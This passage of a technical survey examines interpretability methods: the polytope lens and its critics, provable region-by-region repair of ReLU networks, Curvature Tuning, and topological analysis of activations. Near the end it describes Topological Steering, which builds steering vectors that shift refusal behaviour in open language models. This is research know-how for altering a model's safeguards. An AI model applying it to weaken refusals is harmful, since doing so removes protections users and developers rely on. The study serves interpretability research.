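If small regions have single meanings, nearby activations should come from similar inputs. Black and colleagues grouped activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 with a standard clustering algorithm, read the examples in each cluster, and judged that most clusters had one meaning. Some InceptionV1 clusters contained particular kinds of animal, and some in GPT-2 small contained DNA strings or emotional states. They then clustered GPT-2's spline codes by the number of places where two codes differ. The clusters still made sense, even though spline codes discard the size of every activation. One in an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and one in a later layer grouped different terms for the patients in medical trials.

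These results are weaker support for polytopes than they may appear. In the comments on the paper's forum version, Sharkey said the team had clustered whole activation vectors. A commenter replied that it was fairly intuitive for similar examples to lie close together. It would have been more surprising if the different meanings of a single direction had separated into clusters along it. When Black and colleagues used matrix factorisation to extract 64 directions from one GPT-2 layer, most of these also seemed to have a single meaning. That counts against a strong version of their view, in which even the best directions change meaning from polytope to polytope.

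The next prediction was that networks place more boundaries between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class. Black and colleagues measured boundary density by counting the places where two activations' spline codes differ, then dividing by the distance between the activations. In the example network, (2, 1) and (6, 3) have codes 01 and 11, which differ in one place, and lie 4.47 apart, so the density is 1/4.47, or 0.22. Dividing by distance matters because activations from images of different classes are further apart anyway.

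In the trained InceptionV1, density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes, but not in an untrained copy. Black and colleagues call the difference "small, but significant". The p-value of 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶ rules out chance but doesn't measure the size of the effect. The difference grew towards the output, as they expected, because early layers represent lines and curves that have little to do with an image's class.

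Their last prediction was that scaling an activation would change the network's output class where the activation crossed many boundaries. They scaled hidden activations in InceptionV1 up and down and recorded the class scores and the local boundary density. Density peaked about halfway between the original activation and zero. When they scaled activations up, they found few boundaries but many class changes. They concluded that dense boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range where a direction keeps its meaning. The same peak appeared when they scaled random noise, so even that limit isn't specific to meaningful directions.

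In the example network, the class can change where there is no polytope boundary. As (2, 1) is scaled up, its code changes from 01 to 11 at 4/3 of its original size, but its class changes only when the point has doubled to (4, 2), well inside the new polytope. This is possible because an affine function can change sign anywhere in its region. Black and colleagues suggest something similar for InceptionV1, where large activations can move a long way in the later layers even if the affine map barely changes.

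The tests of clusters and of density are correlational. They compare codes with meanings or classes but change nothing in the network, so, like a successful probe, they don't show whether the network uses the patterns they find. The comparison with an untrained copy shows that training produces the density pattern, but not that the network relies on it. The scaling test does intervene, but multiplying an activation x by c is the same as adding (c − 1)x, so the edit moves the activation along its own direction. The polytope description was used to predict when the output would change, and that prediction only partly held.

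### What stood in the way of a polytope edit

Someone in the comments asked how polytopes would help with a simple edit, taking what photos of sunny days have in common and adding it to a photo of a duck. With directions, you can make this edit by adding a vector. One suggestion for polytopes was to find the neurons that are usually in the same state for sunny photos and switch the duck photo's neurons to match. Sharkey replied that this was one of the major questions to answer before polytopes could be really useful.

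The example network shows why switching neurons is difficult. At (2, 1) the first neuron is off because its sum is −1. Forcing it on without moving the input makes it output −1, which no ReLU can do, and y rises from 1 to 2. This strengthens class A, although the neuron normally pushes the output towards class B. The alternative is to move the input into the polytope with code 11. But that polytope contains both (4, 1), where y = 2, and (5, 3), where y = −2, so specifying the target polytope doesn't determine even the class.

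Black and colleagues list general problems with polytopes that would all hinder an editing method, though they don't set out to explain why one is lacking. The first problem is the number of polytopes, and they suggest working with groups of spline codes instead of single ones. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) later ran 220,738 samples through a small transformer and found 67,313 different codes in the first MLP layer and 145,834 in the second. Codes in the second layer averaged only 1.5 samples each, too few to work out what a code means or what editing it would do.

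Under the polytope lens, directions are also valid only locally. A vector that adds the concept "sunny" in one polytope may have a different effect in the next, so a researcher would need to know where each vector works.

Another problem is that clustering assigns each activation to only one cluster. A photo of a duck on a sunny day belongs to a single cluster, so there is no separate "sunny" part to remove or add elsewhere. Black and colleagues compare this to a dictionary of directions in which only one entry can be active, and say that a good description would allow several to be active at once. Sharkey considered looking for directions among the spline codes, but strongly expected them to interact, so that adding them would not always work.

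Most language models do not have exact polytopes. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU, so its neurons have no sharp point at which they switch on. The spline theory can handle this by letting each entry in a code take any value between 0 and 1 and averaging the affine maps accordingly, but this blurs the boundaries between polytopes. Attention is harder to fit in because it multiplies activations from different tokens, so the polytopes at one token depend on the other tokens. Black and colleagues left open how to handle attention.

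Of these complications, they write, "They will need to give us greater predictive power to be worth the cost." In their discussion they say they are not sure whether the complications are worth it.

A region-based edit is still possible. Each of their clusters had an average, and moving an activation towards it takes only the arithmetic that Shafran and colleagues used in 2026. By 2021, researchers who repair faulty networks had already changed the functions that networks compute on chosen linear regions. But in 2022, polytopes still had no edit whose effect anyone could describe in terms of concepts.

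### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda raised a problem specific to transformers. Before each layer processes an activation, a step called LayerNorm subtracts the average of the activation's numbers and rescales the result to a roughly fixed length. A concept stored as a direction survives the rescaling, but one stored as a polytope might not, because the activation could end up in a different polytope. Nanda suggested that this should push models towards meaningful directions.

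Sharkey agreed that this seemed reasonable, and added that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passes through zero, for example, scaling up an activation never moves it out of its polytope, and polytopes are essentially directions. The example network breaks this condition only because of the constant −4. Without that constant, tripling (2, 1) would triple the output and leave the class unchanged. Sharkey maintained that each layer is still nonlinear, and that polytopes matter for whatever a perfectly linear model can't explain.

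Nanda answered that this misdescribed the case for directions, which does not assume that networks are linear. Researchers look for directions in the spaces between the nonlinear steps, and study those steps to see how they turn one set of meaningful directions into another. As an example, Nanda cited work on a network that does modular addition. Every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence can't show that they are the natural units for understanding what a network has learned.

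This is a good reply to the complaint about interference, because directions can describe what goes into a nonlinear step and what comes out. It doesn't settle how far a direction can be scaled before its effect changes. For GPT-2, part of the answer came from a later post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*. LayerNorm sends an activation and any positive multiple of it to the same point, so scaling the whole activation cannot change which affine map the next MLP layer applies. If we ignore the mean subtraction and just rescale to length 1, (2, 1) and (6, 3) both become (0.89, 0.45), which has code 01. The scaling failure that motivated Black and colleagues was in InceptionV1, which has no LayerNorm, so it doesn't carry over directly to an MLP layer that follows LayerNorm.

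The protection doesn't extend to steering. A commenter on the post pointed out, and its author accepted, that adding a second vector to an activation can still push it across a boundary. Steering can therefore cross boundaries unless the steering vector is parallel to the activation. Polytopes could in principle help explain why strong steering breaks a model's output, even though they don't supply the steering vector.

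### What the researchers did next

Black and colleagues posted their polytope work on 23 September 2022. Two months later, Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) judged that there were "no clear implications" for how to use the framework to interpret networks better. It described the clearest sign of progress in interpretability as "new affordances", meaning concrete things that researchers can do differently after a result. By this standard, it called the current practical utility of polytopes "negligible".

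The retrospective is unusually direct evidence that usefulness affected which description researchers pursued. Conjecture, which had paid for the work, accepted that it offered a new perspective but criticized it for giving people nothing new to do. The lack of an edit may not have been the only reason. An affordance can be a better way to read a network as well as a way to change one, Conjecture criticized its other projects almost as harshly, and the tests had given modest support at best to polytopes as a description.

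After the polytope paper, Sharkey and two of his co-authors turned to sparse autoencoders, publishing *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* that December. Like the polytope work, the new method aimed to separate mixed-up concepts, but its units were directions, and several could be active at once. On artificial data with twice as many concepts as dimensions, it recovered the directions that had generated the data. The results on a small language model were much less clear, and Sharkey later called them underwhelming. The report tested whether the autoencoder found the right directions but did not try editing with them, so at this stage the method was attractive because it could take an activation apart.

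Beren Millidge, another author of the polytope paper, went further in favour of directions in *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*. Millidge argued, on evidence described as circumstantial, that representations in networks are almost entirely linear. If so, anyone who found the right directions could amplify a representation, remove it or mix it with others. Millidge presented this control as a benefit that would follow from linearity, and argued for linearity on other grounds.

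Sharkey did not settle on directions either. In a comment looking back on the sparse autoencoder work, Sharkey wrote that sparse autoencoder features are separable in the activations but may not match the units the network uses. By 2025 Sharkey was working on a method that divides up a network's weights rather than its activations. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2025) that the method focuses more on a network's computations and less on their results.

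The method looks for components that add up to the original weights, with each component as simple as possible and only a few needed for any one input. During training, it estimates from gradients which components matter most for an input, runs the network with only those, and adjusts them until the output matches the original. The result records which parts of the network handle a given input, as a spline code does. The method also includes an intervention, which the polytope work does not, because leaving out the other components is a form of ablation.

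Other researchers have continued to study polytopes, and some of their work is still correlational. In *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns*, Bosca, Tanweer and colleagues (2025) treated the polytopes of small classifiers as a graph, linking neighbours, and used a standard method to split it in two. The split appeared to correlate with the boundary between the two classes.

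Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used interventions to look for larger regions in language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very", and recorded the activations A and B at the last token after the first layer. They then ran the model on the first prompt with A replaced by A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how much the output changed.

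For prompts with different meanings, the output hardly changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then hardly changed again. For similar prompts, it changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that dissimilar prompts lie in different "stable regions", where small changes have little effect on the model's output. Untrained models showed no jumps, and the jumps became sharper with training and model size. The pattern also appeared in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

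Hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer switched sign along a path that crossed one such boundary. This fits the idea that a useful region contains many polytopes, and suggests that most polytope boundaries make little difference to the output. Unlike Black and colleagues, Janiak and colleagues had a causal test for regions. Their edit again moved one activation in a straight line towards another, and they used it to find where the regions end, not to steer the model.

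## Repairing networks region by region: an edit that existed in 2021

Computer scientists could edit a network's linear regions, and prove that the edit had the intended effect, before the polytope lens appeared. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gave the basic method. The user supplies a faulty network and a specification, which lists inputs, or whole polytopes of inputs, with the outputs allowed for each. The method changes one layer so that the network meets the specification, or proves that no such change to that layer exists. Fine-tuning on the faulty inputs doesn't prove that the network meets the specification, and it often worsens behaviour on other inputs.

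### Two jobs for one weight

A weight in a ReLU network helps decide which neurons are on for a given input, and therefore where the boundaries between linear regions lie. It also helps set the affine function inside each region. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a network that has a single input x. For positive x, its output is

y = h₃ − h₂, with h₂ = max(0, x) and h₃ = max(0, x − 1).

When x is between 0 and 1, only h₂ is on, and y = −x. When x is between 1 and 2, both neurons are on, and y = −1. Doubling the weight from x to h₃ makes h₃ = max(0, 2x − 1). The output where both neurons are on becomes x − 1, but the boundary where h₃ turns on also moves from 1 to 0.5. Because inputs can cross boundaries when the weights change, the output does not respond linearly to those changes, and repairing even one layer of an ordinary network is NP-hard.

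Their solution is a decoupled network, which has two copies of the weights and works as follows.

1. The activation channel runs the input through the original weights and records which neurons are on.
2. The value channel runs the same input through its own weights. Each neuron passes on its sum if its partner in the activation channel was on, and outputs zero otherwise, whatever the sign of its own sum.
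3. The output of the value channel is the output of the network.

While the two sets of weights are equal, the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. A repair changes only the value weights, so the region boundaries stay where they were. For any fixed input, the on/off states are then constants and everything else is linear. If Δ lists the changes to one layer's value weights, the new output is

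N′(x) = N(x) + JₓΔ,

where Jₓ contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. In an ordinary network this formula would be an approximation for small changes, but in a decoupled one it is exact for changes of any size. It also holds for smooth activation functions such as tanh, because the value channel replaces the curve with its tangent at the point that the activation channel reached.

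### The smallest repair

Suppose the output at x = 0.5, now −0.5, has to lie between −1 and −0.8, and the output at x = 1.5, now −1, has to lie between −0.2 and 0. Let Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights from x to h₂ and h₃, and Δ₄ the change to the constant in h₃. The requirements are

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8,

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0.

The upper line requires Δ₂ to be between 0.6 and 1. A larger Δ₂ also lowers the output at 1.5, which the other changes would have to offset, so the smallest repair sets Δ₂ to 0.6. The lower line then requires 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ to be at least 1.7. Each unit of Δ₃ adds 1.5 to this sum and each unit of Δ₄ adds only 1, so the smallest repair sets Δ₄ to 0 and Δ₃ to 1.7/1.5, or about 1.13. The outputs become −0.8 and −0.2, the nearest allowed values.

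Minimising the total size of the changes under linear inequalities is a linear program, which standard software solves in polynomial time. Classification fits the same form, because requiring the right class to score higher than each other class gives a set of linear inequalities.

A specification can also cover infinitely many inputs, such as a requirement that every x from 0.5 to 1.5 give an output between −0.8 and −0.4. The network is affine from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5, and a straight line stays within limits if both its ends do. Four checks are therefore enough: one at 0.5, one at 1.5, and two at 1, where the functions on either side may differ. Only Δ₂ = −0.2 satisfies the limits at 0.5 and on the left of 1, and it also passes the other two checks.

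With more inputs, the corners of a polytope serve the same purpose as the ends of an interval. Every point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, and an affine function turns a weighted average of inputs into the same weighted average of outputs. If the outputs at the corners all satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so does every output in between. The software therefore needs the corners of every linear region that overlaps the specified polytope. Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute these corners for lines through the input space of large networks and for planes through the input space of medium-sized ones, but not for anything of higher dimension.

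### Three tests against fine-tuning

For their largest test, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights. It was 93.6% accurate on ordinary photos from nine classes but only 18.6% accurate on 752 photos chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong. The specification required the repaired network to classify all 752 correctly. Seven of the ten layers they tried could be edited to meet it, two provably could not, and the software ran out of time on the last.

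The next network read handwritten digits and was 20% accurate on versions blurred by artificial fog. They specified 100 lines through the space of images, each running from a clean digit to its foggy version, and required the same answer at every density of fog along the line. This came to 16,024 corners.

The third network advises pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. It has five inputs, too many to list all the regions, so they repaired it on ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices of its input space that contained violations of a safety rule. The rule allowed either of two answers, but a linear program cannot express an either-or condition, so they required whichever of the two the faulty network already scored higher. A repair existed only for the last layer.

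The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. "Similar inputs" are faulty inputs of the same kind that were not part of the repair.

| Task | Method | Loss on other inputs | Gain on similar inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Provable repair, best layer | 5.3 | not tested | 8 minutes |
| Photos | Fine-tuning, two settings | 13.4 and 15.4 | not tested | 2.6 and 1.4 hours |
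| Foggy digits | Provable repair, layer 2 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 11 minutes |
| Foggy digits | Provable repair, layer 3 | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 seconds |
| Foggy digits | Fine-tuning, better setting | 3.2 | 60.0 | 2 seconds |
| Foggy digits | Fine-tuning, worse setting | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | Provable repair | 0 | 94.7 | 21 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | Fine-tuning | 11.9 | about 96 | over an hour, unfinished |

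The collision-avoidance result is the clearest success. The repaired network kept all 5,466 of its correct answers on the control set, while fine-tuning turned 650 of them into errors. Fine-tuning also raised the number of errors on the sampled repair points from 3 to 181.

The photo result is slightly optimistic because the 5.3-point loss is for the best of several layers, judged on the same validation photos that measure the loss. Repairing earlier layers could cause a much larger loss. On foggy digits, fine-tuning with well-chosen settings generalised better than the provable repair and lost about as much elsewhere. But fine-tuning can't guarantee the answer between the points it samples on each line, and its results depended heavily on the settings.

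### Patching a single region

Keeping the boundaries fixed can introduce jumps in the output that the original network didn't have. After the two-point repair above, the example network's output is −1.6x below x = 1 and about 0.53x − 1 above it, so it jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at the boundary. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) object to these discontinuities, and to the way changing one layer's weights can affect inputs far from the faulty one. Their method leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network that acts almost only inside one linear region.

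Their example has two inputs between 0 and 1, and an output that should stay between 0 and 2:

y = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂).

The output violates the limits only where both neurons are on. In that region y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives 2.6 at (0.9, 0.9). The repair adds an affine function p on this region, chosen to keep the largest change to the output as small as possible. Fu and Li print the patch −½x₁ − ½x₂, which lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) to 1.7 but also lowers it to −0.3 at the corner (0.2, 0.4), below the lower limit. The patch ½ − ½x₁ − x₂ satisfies both limits at all four corners and also changes the output by at most 1.

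To confine p to its region, they build a support network g that outputs 1 inside the region and falls steeply to 0 outside it. The repaired network is

f(x) + max(0, p(x) + Kg(x) − K) − max(0, −p(x) + Kg(x) − K),

where K is at least as large as p ever gets in either direction. Inside the region g = 1, the K terms cancel, and what remains is f + p. Where g = 0, both added terms are zero and the network is unchanged. If the fall is steep enough, regions that don't touch the patched one keep their outputs exactly, and neighbours that met the specification still do.

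This method also avoids the limit of two dimensions when it repairs individual inputs. Listing all the regions in an area takes a lot of computation, but finding the region around a single input is easy. One inequality per neuron defines that region, computed from the neuron's value and gradient at the input. Fu and Li could therefore patch regions in the full 784-dimensional input space of a digit classifier. After 100 patches, its test accuracy was 99.0%, compared with 96.1% after Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair and 81.9% after fine-tuning. On a simpler collision-avoidance network with three inputs, they patched all 87 faulty regions and accuracy changed from 97.9% to 97.8%, while the earlier method left it at 85.6%.

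The digit results are also evidence that a single region contains very little. The classifier started at 98.0% accuracy, and the 100 faulty images came from the test set of 10,000, so correcting only those images would raise accuracy by exactly one point. Accuracy rose to 98.1% after 10 patches, 98.5% after 50 and 99.0% after 100, as expected if each patch corrected only its own image. The patches therefore gave no measurable benefit on the rest of the test set. They are also large, because each needs roughly one number per input for each inequality. With 784 inputs and 512 hidden neurons, that could come to about 400,000 numbers before pruning, more than the whole classifier has.

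For larger networks, Fu and Li attach the patch at a hidden layer, so that it acts only when the activation there lies in a given region. They tested this on a modified AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters. Repairing its errors on 50 photos lowered its accuracy on ordinary photos from 83.1% to 81.3%, while the decoupled repair lowered it to 68.9%. A steering vector cannot provide this kind of region-dependent edit, but the user of the patch still has to specify what the output should be.

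### Softening every boundary at once

Curvature Tuning, a method from 2025, takes the opposite approach to a local patch. It changes all the boundaries in a network together and leaves the weights alone. It replaces each ReLU with

φ(x) = c · x · s(βx/(1 − β)) + (1 − c)(1 − β) ln(1 + exp(x/(1 − β))),

where s is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The left-hand term replaces the neuron's on/off switch with a gradual one, and the right-hand term rounds off the corner of the ReLU. In the basic version c is ½, and β is the only number to choose. As β approaches 1, φ becomes an ordinary ReLU. At β = 0.9, an input of 0 gives 0.03 and an input of 1 still gives almost exactly 1. At β = 0.5 the same inputs give 0.17 and 0.90, so the bend is much more gradual.

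The developers call this steering because a single setting changes the shape of a classifier's decision boundaries. They trained a new final layer on ResNet image classifiers for each of 12 datasets and compared accuracy with and without the softened units. With one β for the whole network, average accuracy rose from 73.96% to 75.34% in the smallest model and from 76.24% to 76.92% in the middle one, and hardly changed in the largest. A version that learns separate values of β and c throughout the network did much better, reaching 81.31% in the middle model. LoRA fine-tuning reached 78.68% with more parameters.

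The headline figure for robustness is a 1,494% improvement against a standard kind of adversarial attack in the largest model. Average accuracy under attack rose from 5.72% to 12.08%. Nearly all of the percentage improvement comes from one dataset, on which softening the model raised accuracy from 0.3% to 13.53%. The developers also picked the β that did best on each benchmark, so these gains are somewhat larger than a user could expect. Adjusting β had almost no effect in two vision transformers, with a relative gain of 0.68% in one and a loss of 0.58% in the other, even after the developers replaced the GELU units with ReLUs.

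### Repair in larger models

Later repair methods have moved towards larger networks, partly by relaxing the exact treatment of regions. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, removed the need for a decoupled network while still covering whole polytopes. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, used output bounds that depend on the new weights to make BERT sentiment classifiers robust to small changes in the input.

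In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repair the dense layer just before the classification layer. Provable repair of transformers had mostly been limited to the final layer, which has only a few rows of weights to adjust. They estimate how each weight change would affect the gap between the right class and its strongest rival, solve for a small change that makes all the gaps large enough, and repeat from the new weights. The estimate is a linear approximation around the current network, so the solution needs checking afterwards. The layer they repaired in BERT uses tanh, which has no linear regions.

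On BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT, the method corrected all 47 to 108 sentences in each repair set, which an attacker had altered to fool the model. On unseen attacks against sentiment classifiers, accuracy rose from 22–23% to 65–69%. But on ordinary sentences that the models had classified perfectly just before the repair, accuracy fell to 91–93% for sentiment and 84–86% for judging whether one sentence implies another. Each repair included a list of 200 or 800 other sentences whose answers had to stay the same. When Hsu and colleagues left this list out, ordinary accuracy fell almost to zero, so a proof about the listed inputs gives little assurance about other inputs.

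*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) brings network editing closer to interpretability by making a network's gradients, rather than its outputs, satisfy fixed constraints. Tao and Thakur tested the method on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with Integrated Gradients, which uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an answer. The edit makes the explanation take a required form, which may be useful to a developer but doesn't test whether the explanation was right.

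### Why these edits explained little

Provable repair appeared a year before the polytope lens, so it was already possible to intervene on a network using its linear regions. But the repair methods would have been little help to researchers who wanted to know what a region means, mainly because the user chooses the output in advance and a solver finds weights that produce it. In a steering experiment, the researcher changes something inside the network on the basis of a hypothesis, and the resulting output may contradict that hypothesis. A successful repair can't provide this kind of test, because the method guarantees the output. A successful ROME edit is weaker evidence about where a fact is stored for the same reason. A proof that a layer has no repair is more informative, but it shows what changes to that layer can achieve, not what the layer represents.

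The specifications also contain no internal concepts. The lines from clean to foggy digits come closest because each varies one recognisable property. But Sotoudeh and Thakur drew those lines between images, and the repair works whether or not the network represents fog. Curvature Tuning is even further from a concept, because the same β softens boundaries whether or not they separate anything of interest, such as dogs from cats.

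Scale was also an obstacle. The region around a single input is easy to compute, but in the digit classifier, patching it corrected essentially one image. An area large enough to correspond to a concept would contain a huge number of regions, and the methods of 2021 could list them only along lines and planes or in very small networks. The groups of neighbouring polytopes that Black and colleagues had in mind fall between these extremes. To repair such a group, someone would have to find it and then decide what the network should output there.

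Some repair research tries to find the parts of a network responsible for an error, using gradients, activation values or causal models. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) criticises these methods because they give no guarantee and cannot cover an infinite set of inputs. Researchers concerned with aircraft safety have good reason to value a guarantee above an account of the mechanism. Interpretability researchers wanted that account, so an edit that worked without explaining the mechanism gave them little reason to adopt regions.

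A partial exception is *Prophecy* (2025), a tool that finds patterns of neurons being on or off that imply a property of the output, such as a particular class. If a proof succeeds, the pattern defines a region of inputs on which the network always gives that class. The tool can be used to formally explain a network's behaviour, and a repair method called NNrepair uses the patterns as its standard of correct behaviour. These regions have labels that a repair can use, but the labels are the network's own output classes and don't name anything the network computes on the way to its answer.

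## Topological descriptions: from Betti numbers to choosing steering vectors

By 2021, researchers could edit a network's linear regions. Two methods first applied topology to activation steering in 2026. Both analyse the shape of a cloud of activations and then steer by adding a vector. They mainly use the simplest part of persistent homology, which tracks how the separate pieces of a cloud join up.

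### Persistent homology on five points

Scattered points have no pieces or loops until someone decides which points are close enough to connect. Persistent homology tries every distance instead of choosing one. Take the points

A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0), C = (3, 4), D = (0, 4) and E = (9, 0).

The first four points are the corners of a rectangle, and E lies off to the right. As we raise ε from zero, we connect any two points at most ε apart and fill in every triangle whose corners are all connected.

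| Scale ε | What happens | Pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every point is separate | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | A joins B, and C joins D | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | B joins C, and A joins D, which closes the rectangle | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | The diagonals connect and triangles fill the rectangle | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | B joins E | 1 | 0 |

The loop is born at scale 4 and dies at 5. All five pieces are born at 0, and one dies each time two merge, so the deaths are at 3, 3, 4 and 6. The last piece never dies. A persistence diagram plots these births and deaths. Researchers usually treat features that last across a wide range of scales as real and short-lived ones as noise.

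The four deaths are also the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points. Kruskal's algorithm builds such a tree by going through the pairs from nearest to furthest and keeping a link only if it joins two separate pieces. Here it keeps AB, CD, BC and BE. It rejects AD because A and D are already in the same piece by then. Each link it keeps merges two pieces, so the link's length is a death scale.

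The sum of these lengths, 16, is the total zero-dimensional persistence. It is easy to compute because it requires only the distances between pairs of points. Finding loops also requires triangles, and 100 points can form 161,700 of them. But the sum partly measures size, so doubling all the coordinates raises it to 32 even though the topology stays the same.

### Betti numbers from layer to layer

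In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) measured how the shape of a class of inputs changes as it passes through a classifier. They thought it misguided to follow a single cat picture through a network when the object of interest is the set of all cat pictures. They built three data sets with known shapes: nine discs filling the holes in a larger disc, nine pairs of interlocked rings, and nine nests of concentric spheres. They then trained at least 30 small networks of each design until each classified every training point correctly, and computed the Betti numbers of one class after each layer.

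Layers stretch some parts of the data and squeeze others, which makes ordinary distances hard to compare between layers. Naitzat and colleagues therefore linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured distance by counting the steps between points. Since they knew the correct Betti numbers of the input, they chose a scale that reproduced them and used it for all the layers.

The class nearly always ended up as a single piece with no holes. ReLU networks simplified it fastest and tanh networks slowest. A ReLU sends every negative number to zero, while tanh sends different numbers to different values, except when rounding makes them equal. The interlocked rings took the most layers to simplify. In networks with fewer layers, most of the change happened in the final layers.

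They found a similar pattern in networks that distinguished handwritten zeros from other digits. At the finest of three scales, the first three Betti numbers of the zeros added up to 525 at the input, 199 after one ReLU layer, and 1 from the sixth layer on. With tanh units, the total was still 9 after ten layers. At the coarsest scale, however, the total was already 1 at the input, so the network had nothing to simplify. The true Betti numbers of real images are unknown, so they can't be used to determine which scale is right.

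These experiments compared networks of different designs, which shows what speeds up the change of shape. They did not test whether a network classifies well because the shape becomes simpler, and Naitzat and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism. A successful probe has the same limitation, because it does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds.

*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2025) gives two reasons for caution. First, it repeats an argument from earlier work that a final linear classifier needs only a flat boundary between the classes, whatever the topology of each class. Second, it introduces a measurement that does not depend on distances. A continuous map can change the topology of a closed, bounded shape only by merging different points into one. Beshkov used the linear regions of ReLU networks to find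 which inputs each network merged. On all three simulated data sets, the Betti numbers fell much more gradually than in the earlier counts. The early layers had apparently pushed parts of the shape close together without merging them, which changes the geometry but not the topology.

### Imposing a shape during training

By about 2020, researchers could intervene on topology by changing how a network trains. Birth and death scales are distances between particular points, so they have gradients. In the five-point example, the last death is at 6 because B and E are 6 apart, and moving E one unit closer to B lowers that death to 5. A training loss can therefore penalise unwanted pieces or loops, and gradient descent can adjust the weights to remove them.

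Unlike ablation or steering, this intervention produces a new network. It can show how a network behaves when training forces its activations into a certain shape, but not whether an existing network uses the shape its activations already have.

*Topological Steering* (Guérand and Nguyen, 2026) also reports that the field stalled because these losses became too slow and used too much memory when training large models. Naitzat and colleagues report that training one of their small networks took at most ten minutes, but computing a single Betti number took up to 30 minutes, and finding a suitable scale took more than 80. A topological loss requires such calculations repeatedly during training, whereas building a steering vector requires them only once, on a few hundred stored activations.

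### Choosing the examples

Topological Steering addresses a weakness of the mean-difference vector. If the examples of a behaviour form several clusters, their average may fall between the clusters and represent none of them well. Guérand and Nguyen tested their method on refusal, using one set of prompts that models tend to refuse and another that they tend to answer. The method has six steps:

1. Record the activation at the last token of each prompt in one layer, and reduce all the activations to a smaller set of principal components (192 in the main run).
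2. Compute a persistence diagram for each set of prompts.
3. Match the features of the two diagrams as closely as possible. Keep the features of the refused prompts that are long-lived and have no close match among the answered ones.
4. For each feature kept, set the scale just below its death and collect the prompts in the piece that is about to merge.
5. Take the average activation of that piece and subtract the average of the nearest answered prompts, 128 of them in the main run.
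6. Average the resulting vectors, seven at most in the main run, and add a multiple of the result to the activation at the last token.

The fourth step requires a choice that the diagram does not determine. When AB merges with CD at scale 4 in the example, either could count as the piece that died, because both appeared at scale 0. Guérand and Nguyen choose using rules based on size and other scores, and describe the result as an approximation.

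They judged a vector by how well it separates the two sets on prompts they had not used to build it. The score is the difference between the two sets' average activations along the vector, divided by the standard deviation of all the activations along it.

| Model | Layer | Mean-difference vector | Topological vector | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 13 of 42 | 0.499 | 1.249 | 0.750 |
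| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 of 28 | 1.948 | 1.966 | 0.018 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 20 of 36 | 1.981 | 1.987 | 0.006 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 20 of 48 | 1.977 | 1.983 | 0.006 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 of 28 | 1.974 | 1.979 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 32 | 1.972 | 1.974 | 0.001 |

With two sets of equal size, this score cannot exceed 2, because a gap of g between the averages makes the standard deviation at least g/2. The mean-difference vector was already close to that limit in five of the six models, so there was almost no room for improvement. Guérand and Nguyen also tried 13 layers in each model and reported the one with the largest gain on the held-out prompts, which could produce a tiny positive gain by chance. A separately tuned run on Llama 3.1 8B gave gains between 0.008 and 0.013 with five random seeds, so the improvement there is repeatable but very small.

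The gain in Gemma is too large to dismiss in this way. However, choosing the layer with the largest gain favours layers where the mean-difference vector does unusually badly. Comparing each vector at its own best layer would be fairer. A comparison with an ordinary clustering algorithm would also help, since any sensible way of clustering the prompts might have produced the same benefit.

Guérand and Nguyen tested behaviour only in Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the steered model with the unsteered one. Refusal changed by 18 percentage points according to one automated judge, while two other measures changed by one and two points. They did not run the mean-difference vector for comparison, so these figures can't show that topology improved the steering. They see the method's advantage as being able to inspect which prompts a vector came from, and do not claim that it beats the best existing methods.

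### Choosing the layer

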